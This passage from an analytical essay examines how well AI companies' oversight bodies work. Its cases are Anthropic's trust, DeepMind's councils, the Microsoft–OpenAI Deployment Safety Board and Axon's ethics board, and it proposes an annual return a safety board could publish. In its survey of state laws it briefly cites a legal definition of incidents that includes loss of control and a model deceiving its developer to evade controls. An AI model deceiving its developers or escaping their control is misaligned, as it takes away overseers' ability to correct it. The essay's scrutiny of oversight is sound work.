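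Some readers who discussed the essay thought a check on the trustees was reasonable, since nobody outside the trust elects them. They worried more about who would hold that power. Amazon and Google owned large stakes, and an activist investor might buy enough shares to remove the trust's protection and install managers who cared only about profit. Another reader distinguished bodies that are ineffective by design from those ineffective in practice. Publishing the agreement could settle only whether the trust is ineffective by design.

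*Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt*, a *Wall Street Journal* article that Bilanz published in German on 22 October 2026, called Anthropic's trust opaque. The trust's terms were still secret then, but Anthropic published the agreement with its share filing four days later.

The filing largely resolves the worry about Amazon and Google. They are among the main holders of a class of shares that normally has no votes, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The trust's share has no expiry date. The seven founders jointly control another special share that carries 50.1 percent of the general vote, so an activist investor cannot outvote them. That share carries those votes until the number of founders in their holding company has been below three for 90 days.

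But on Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. The trust is therefore well protected against outside investors, but less so against the people whose decisions it is most likely to question. The founders include the chief executive and the president, so the outcome of a serious dispute could depend on the employees.

OpenAI's history suggests employees are an unreliable safeguard. When its board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, a staff revolt and pressure from investors brought him back within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. Anthropic's employees may care more about safety than OpenAI's did, but many own shares that would lose value if the company held back an important model.

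Outsiders would also struggle to enforce the agreement. The trustees, the company and the holder of the founders' share can each enforce it. Other shareholders must hold at least 10 percent of the relevant votes for a year before they sue and throughout the case, according to Sharma. At the $1.5 trillion valuation KSL gave before the listing, such a stake would probably cost more than $50 billion.

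The essay's narrow suspicion that the trust lacks real power now looks wrong, because the trust has the right to choose most of the board. The essay's broader concern remains, since nobody has seen the trust use that power against the founders' wishes. The trust's most likely weaknesses are slowness and a lack of technical expertise.

### Google DeepMind's two councils

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, has an internal Responsibility and Safety Council that recommends whether a project should go ahead and on what terms. A second council, the AGI Safety Council, works on extreme risks from future systems that could match or exceed people at most mental tasks. The company has named the leaders of both. Lila Ibrahim, its chief operating officer, and Helen King, a vice president, lead the first, and Shane Legg, a co-founder, leads the second. All three are senior staff, so the councils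 are closer to management committees than to independent boards.

There appears to be no public list of the other members or count of the projects the councils have reviewed, changed or stopped. The best evidence that the councils are active dates from 2022, when DeepMind wrote that its review committee, apparently a predecessor of the first council, met every two weeks. The best sign of weakness, though indirect, is that Google made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available in March 2025 about three weeks before publishing a short safety document for it. A diligent council might have insisted on having the document ready, but Google called the release experimental, and the delay may have had nothing to do with either council.

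Silence adds almost no evidence about whether these councils are working. If four serious issues arise each year and outsiders learn of one in every hundred that a working council catches, the formula for silence makes three quiet years only about 1.1 times as likely from a council that isn't working as from one that is. An observer who started with a one in three chance that the council wasn't working would end at about 35 percent. Anyone assessing these councils should keep their starting estimate and ask for the number of cases.

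### The Deployment Safety Board and the tests in India

Microsoft and OpenAI created the processes for a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. The board was to review models above agreed levels of ability before either company released them, so it had both the power to approve releases and a rule for which models were referred to it.

In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. The public learned of this in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described it to the *New York Times*. He said colleagues had told him that the board found out through reports of Bing behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider release. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, it acknowledged that some had used an early version of GPT-4 and that the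 board had not reviewed them beforehand. OpenAI's published reply defended its safety record in general terms.

The journalist Keach Hagey later reported that OpenAI's independent directors had not known about the missing approval either. One of them heard about it from an employee in a hallway, after a six-hour board meeting at which management had not mentioned it. According to Hagey, Altman also told the directors that the safety board had approved three new GPT-4 features, but when Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the paperwork, she found approval for only one. An investigator should likewise check each claimed approval against a dated document.

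The safety board certainly wasn't given the information it needed about this case. If Kokotajlo's second-hand account is right, the board also failed to act once it knew, which suggests neglect or a lack of power. Its visible output would not have helped an outsider. In October 2023, Microsoft cited GPT-4 as a model that had gone through the board's review process, but readers could not tell from this that a test had come before the review.

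### Google's external council and Axon's ethics board

On 26 March 2019, Google announced a council of eight outside experts who would meet four times that year and advise it on AI. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, the president of a conservative think tank, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member withdrew within days. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met. The episode shows that Google could end the council whenever it became inconvenient, though not whether the members would have been diligent.

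Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, had an ethics board that published a report in 2019 advising against face recognition on body cameras. Axon agreed not to sell the feature. An outsider judging the board by its published advice and the company's replies would have rated it highly.

In the spring of 2022, the board voted eight to four against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced a plan to put such drones in schools. The board had never reviewed that use. Nine members resigned within days, and Axon paused the project.

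The board's earlier success did not last either. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with face recognition. Axon called the trial early research, and the technology had improved since 2019. But the board that had objected was gone, and its former chair, Barry Friedman, criticised the trial.

### Whether resignation is a good sign

Members who resign in protest have usually read the papers, formed a view and cared enough to give up their position, so they are unlikely to have been neglectful or captured. Their resignations also suggest that they had no other way left to influence the company, because people who can still win an argument seldom leave. The resignations at Axon were therefore evidence that the members who left were diligent and that the board was powerless.

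Suppose that each year 10 percent of diligent but powerless boards lose most of their members to protest resignations, compared with 1 percent of working boards and 0.1 percent of neglectful ones. If the three kinds are equally common, a board that loses most of its members this way has about a 90 percent chance of having been powerless, a 9 percent chance of having been working and a 1 percent chance of having been neglectful. These figures are invented, but the ranking of the three kinds is probably right.

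The resignations may also have helped to pause Axon's drone project. Axon announced the pause at about the same time, but it also faced strong public criticism, so it is hard to tell how much the resignations contributed. The members could resign only once, and Axon was then free to choose their successors.

Members sometimes leave for reasons other than protest. Kreps apparently left Anthropic's board because of a conflict of interest, and Cuéllar left its trust for a job at the company. An investigator should look for a public statement of reasons and check whether several people left at once. A lack of resignations is weak evidence that a body is working, since inattentive members stay as well as contented ones.

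### Which weaknesses were visible in time

| Body | Formal power | Strongest sign of life | Strongest sign of weakness | When outsiders could see the weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most directors | Its appointees held a board majority in April 2026 | It left a board seat empty for over four months | While it was happening |
| Google DeepMind's councils | Advise on projects from inside the company | A predecessor met every two weeks | Nobody outside can count their cases | From the start |
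| Deployment Safety Board | Approves powerful models before release | It reviewed GPT-4 | Microsoft ran tests without its approval | About 18 months later |
| Google's external council | Advice only | None, because it never met | Google could dissolve it at will | From the start |
| Axon's ethics board | Advice only | Axon accepted its advice on face recognition | Axon announced armed drones for schools despite its vote | Its lack of power from the start, the vote only after the announcement |

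Outsiders could find the weaknesses in formal power and membership early, from announcements and lists of directors, but they learned too late that a company had bypassed its board. Microsoft did this in India and Axon with the drones, much as Meta changed its rules in 2025 without consulting its Oversight Board. An investigator cannot find such cases in a board's own record, and so should start from a list of the company's launches and tests and check which ones the board did not see.

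These cases are also a biased sample, because company boards mostly make the news when they fail. Suppose that 60 of 100 boards work and 40 don't, and that reporters write about a quarter of the failures but only one in twenty of the successes. They will cover ten failing boards and three working ones, so 77 percent of the boards in the news will be failing, compared with 40 percent of all boards.

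Microsoft's internal AI ethics committee, Aether, may be a forgotten success. In 2018 Eric Horvitz, who helped lead it, said that Microsoft had given up significant sales because of the committee's advice. He did not name the customers, so nobody outside Microsoft could check the claim, and it attracted far less attention than Google's council, which lasted nine days.

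## What to ask a quiet body to publish

If the documents, incident logs and records of advice aren't enough, an assessor can ask the body for a few facts. The most useful requests take little work to answer, and the answers should differ depending on why the body is quiet.

### Six requests, in order of value for cost

The first thing to ask for is the number of cases the body reviewed in the past year, alongside the number that fell within its remit. A secretary can take the first figure from old agendas and the second from the company's list of launches. If the two match, nobody was withholding cases from the body. Both numbers also serve as denominators for the other figures the body publishes.

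The body should also publish the number of cases it changed, delayed or refused, including any that a developer withdrew after an objection. Several such cases are evidence that the body is neither neglecting its work nor powerless. A count of zero is harder to interpret, because all the cases may have been sound.

For each incident, the body should give three dates: when staff first noticed it, when someone told the body, and when the body first asked a question. It can give these dates without describing what went wrong. A long delay between the first two dates suggests that the body wasn't getting the information it needed, and a long delay between the last two suggests that it neglected the incident. Outsiders can't judge how OpenAI's committee handled the Hugging Face attack, mainly because they don't have these dates.

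Staff hours are harder to collect, but a rough estimate is enough. The body should list separately the hours worked by its members, its own staff, and staff lent by the company. Very few hours per case suggest neglect. If the body's own staff worked no hours, that suggests it has too few resources. A high total is weaker evidence, because people can spend a long time on the wrong question.

The fifth item is a count of dissents, without names. A member who argued for a stricter decision had evidently read the papers, so such a dissent is evidence against neglect and weak evidence against capture of the whole body. A lack of dissents shows little, because members often settle their differences before the vote. At the US Federal Reserve, for instance, the governors in Washington cast only four of the 76 dissenting votes on interest rates between 1994 and 2013, but this doesn't mean they had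 stopped disagreeing.

Finally, for cases where it took no action, the body should sign a nil report stating which cases it looked at and that it found nothing to act on. This helps to distinguish a body with few problems to find from one that isn't looking. Clinics that watch for polio similarly report regularly even when they have seen no cases, so that officials don't mistake missing reports for an absence of polio.

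A neglectful body can sign a nil report too. Suppose 95 percent of working bodies would sign when asked, but only 50 percent of neglectful ones, whose members may hesitate to sign for reviews that never happened. A working body is then only 1.9 times as likely as a neglectful one to sign, but a neglectful body is ten times as likely to refuse. The signature also identifies who should answer if a listed model later turns out to have had an obvious fault.

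### A model annual return

Suppose a company called Brackwater AI has a five-member safety board that is supposed to review every model before the company releases it or uses it widely internally. The board's return for 2026 fits on one page.

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Cases within the remit | 14 (9 public releases and 5 internal models) |
| 2. Cases reviewed | 9 (8 public releases and 1 internal model) |
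| 3. Decisions | 6 approved as submitted, 2 approved after changes, 1 delayed by 19 days, none refused or withdrawn |
| 4. Reasons for changes and delays | A weak block on questions about pathogens; an agent with too much internet access; a faulty hacking test that staff had to repeat |
| 5. Incidents (staff noticed, board told, board's first question) | 3 February, 5 February, 6 February |
| | 20 April, 22 April, 22 April |
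| | 11 June, 2 September, 3 September (internal model) |
| | 9 October, 12 October, 14 October |
| 6. Hours spent on cases | Members 270, board's own staff 0, company staff 640 |
| 7. Dissents | 1, from a member who wanted to delay a model that the board approved as submitted |
| 8. Nil report | "We read the full safety reports on the six models we approved as submitted and found no fault that required action. We did not review five of the cases in line 1." Signed by the chair, 15 January 2027 |

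Lines 1 and 2 show that the board missed five of its 14 cases, and four of those were internal models. The fifth was a public release, which may have been missed because of a clerical error or because a manager called it a minor update. An outsider can check the number of public releases against the company's announcements, but has to take the number of internal models on trust.

According to line 3, the board intervened in three of the nine cases it saw. Even if five of the nine had serious faults, a board that caught only 5 percent of faults would have less than a 1 in 800 chance of catching three or more. Neglect is therefore very unlikely for the cases that reach the board. Line 4 is needed because three trivial changes would have produced the same numbers. These three changes look substantial, and one delayed the company by 19 days, which is mild evidence against capture.

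Three of the incidents in line 5 reached the board within three days. The fourth took 83 days. The board asked its first question the day after it heard about the incident, so the delay arose below the board. That incident involved an internal model, as did most of the missing cases.

Line 6 works out to six hours per member per case, which is enough to read a long safety report but probably not to compare it with the original test records. The board has no staff who could do that. Lines 7 and 8 don't quite agree, because one member evidently thought one of the six models did need action. A reader should ask which model and what happened after its release.

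Brackwater's board seems to work well on the cases it gets, but it sees too few internal models and gets too little independent information. It needs a better referral rule and an analyst or two, and replacing its members would be a mistake.

OpenAI could put most of these lines in the annual report on its mission that it promised California.

### Whether publication makes members less frank

Members may say less if outsiders will read what they say. Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, warned Congress of this in 1993. He feared that publishing the discussions of the Fed's interest-rate committee would turn the record into "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

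The committee soon became a test of his prediction. Its staff had taped meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed that the tapes were then erased. In October 1993, as a congressman pressed the committee, most members learned that typed transcripts still existed. The Federal Reserve agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay and later did the same for new meetings. Economists can therefore compare what members said when they expected privacy with what they said once they knew transcripts would be published.

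Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, used software to analyse the meetings from 1989 to 1997, concentrating on the 19 members who were serving when the news broke. In the debate on setting interest rates, the average member spoke 30 percent more words after the change but asked 29 percent fewer questions. Members had begun to read out prepared statements instead of arguing.

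A simple comparison of before and after could mislead, because the economy changed over those years and staff began to edit the transcripts lightly. So Hansen and colleagues also compared newcomers with veterans at the same meetings. Newcomers have more of a reputation to make, so publication should affect them more. The comparison showed two effects:

- **Preparation.** In the opening discussion of the economy, for which members prepare in advance, newcomers cited more numbers and raised a wider range of topics than before, relative to veterans.
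- **Conformity.** In the policy debate that followed, newcomers made fewer statements, asked far fewer questions, kept to a narrower range of topics and became less likely to voice disagreement with Greenspan.

As a check, the economists repeated the analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990 and found almost no significant effects. With that false date, newcomers' use of numbers in the opening discussion still rose by an estimated 48 percent, about as much as after the real change, though the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from chance. The increased use of numbers is therefore weaker evidence of preparation than it first appears. The wider range of topics is stronger evidence, because the analysis found no similar widening with the false date.

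Hansen and colleagues weighed the two effects by measuring how well each member's topics predicted what other members talked about later. Newcomers became more influential by this measure, including on Greenspan, and the economists concluded that the gain from preparation was at least as strong as the loss from conformity. That conclusion is reasonable within the limits of the measure, but members can take up a bad idea, and the study did not test whether the committee's decisions improved.

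The annual return requires much less detail than a transcript, which records every word under the speaker's name. It should therefore discourage candour less, though nobody has measured this for an AI board. The line on dissents is the riskiest, because colleagues on a five-member board will know who dissented, and managers may guess. The board could instead publish the total number of dissents every three years. The study also suggests a sensible division, in which the board publishes what members do before the debate, such as the cases they read and the hours they spend, and keeps the debate private.

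### Activity for show

If outsiders judge a board by how many changes it demands, the board can demand trivial ones, and developers can help by padding their drafts with things to change. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the general problem that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim at it.

Hansen and colleagues cite models of reputation in which people who know their own ability take unexpected positions to look clever. Newcomers at the Federal Reserve mostly conformed in the policy debate instead. The extra numbers they quoted may have been partly for show, since quoting a statistic is an easy way to look prepared, but show alone would not explain why colleagues took up their topics.

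The best protection against padding is to set no target for changes or delays. A short reason for each change, as in line 4, makes padding easier to spot, and an inspector can read two or three cases chosen at random. Nil reports also help, because a board that found nothing can respectably say so and has less reason to invent a fault.

### Commercial and security secrets

Companies have secrets worth keeping, and even a count can reveal one if there are few cases. If a company plans two big launches a year and its board reports one delay, a rival may work out which model has problems.

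Publishing later solves much of the secrecy problem. Information about a model is less useful to rivals once the model is on sale, so a return published in January can usually cover the previous year. The Federal Reserve's five-year delay would be too long for AI, because the models and perhaps the board's members would have changed by then. Publishing totals also protects secrets, as the US surveillance court does with its yearly counts. But a total that combines several companies or years hides which board is failing and when.

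When material is too sensitive to publish, the remaining option is confidential inspection. Illinois's new *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has a workable version. Auditors will see unredacted documents, but the company may require them to read on its premises and forbid them to copy anything or take notes. The public gets a redacted report, with a description of what the company removed and why, as far as secrecy allows. Readers still have to trust the auditor, so it matters that the law bars the auditor and the company from having a financial interest in each other and forbids the company to make payment depend on the audit's result.

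### What the law requires in December 2026

No law yet requires an AI company's oversight body to publish a return like Brackwater's. According to the law firm Cooley's briefing *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the rules in California, New York and the European Union mainly require companies to disclose how they manage risk, while Illinois adds independent verification.

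| Rules | Status | What companies or officials must disclose | Is the oversight body's own activity visible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Safety policies, a report on each new model, and anonymised incident totals from January 2027 | Only if the company's own policy gives the body a role |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The same policies and model reports, and incident totals from January 2028 | As in California |
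| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with policies and audits required from 2028 | Similar policies and model reports, redacted audits, and incident totals from January 2029 | Partly, through the auditor |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary for companies | Summaries of policies and model reports, where needed to deal with serious risks | Mainly to the regulator |

The three state laws place their heaviest duties on companies that develop the largest models and have revenue above $500 million a year. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires these companies to publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes, among other things, their "internal governance practices". A company could comply by writing that a committee reviews every model, without disclosing what the committee decided.

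One clause could reveal more, because it also requires the company to summarise, with each new model, the steps it took to follow its framework. If the framework requires a board review, the summary should presumably mention it, and an outsider could count these mentions to estimate how many cases the board saw. This works only for models the company makes available to others. Summaries of the risks from internal models go to the state confidentially.

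California's incident totals will also show little about any one board. *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, a page from the state's emergency services office (Cal OES), lists the first report as due on 1 January 2027. The report will not name companies, and the definition of a critical incident is narrow. For example, loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls counts only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face caused no known injuries, so lawyers could argue over whether a company would have to report a similar attack.

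New York's framework and model reports are identical to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days (New York State Senate, 2026). The shorter deadline helps the state respond but doesn't show when a board learned of the incident. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the act also creates an office that can make rules. Anyone who wants boards to publish counts could ask that office whether it can require this.

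Illinois comes closest. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first state to require independent safety audits. Each year the auditor must assess whether the company has complied with its framework and whether the senior people responsible have real authority. The lead auditor signs the report, and the company must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving it. If the framework assigns a board to approve releases, the auditor can check whether the board did so. But the law doesn't mention safety boards, and if a company leaves its board out of the framework, the auditor has less reason to check the board's work.

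The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter asks them to assign oversight of serious risks to a supervisory board or another independent body, and to give the European Commission's AI Office their frameworks and model reports. The AI Office can therefore learn who is responsible for oversight and ask what they did. The public may see only summaries, and the code does not ask for counts of a board's reviews or refusals.

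California and Illinois also require large developers to let safety staff report dangers anonymously. At least every quarter, developers must give these reports and the company's responses to officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses. This makes it harder for managers to keep safety information from a board, but it doesn't automatically help a body whose members aren't directors, such as Anthropic's trust. An assessor should therefore ask how many of these reports the directors received, when they received them, and whether anyone passed them on to the oversight body.

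A company that publishes a return voluntarily also takes on some legal risk. All three states forbid large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their own frameworks, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. In California the penalty can reach $1 million per violation. A company could therefore face a fine for publishing a nil report on reviews that never took place, if its framework required those reviews.
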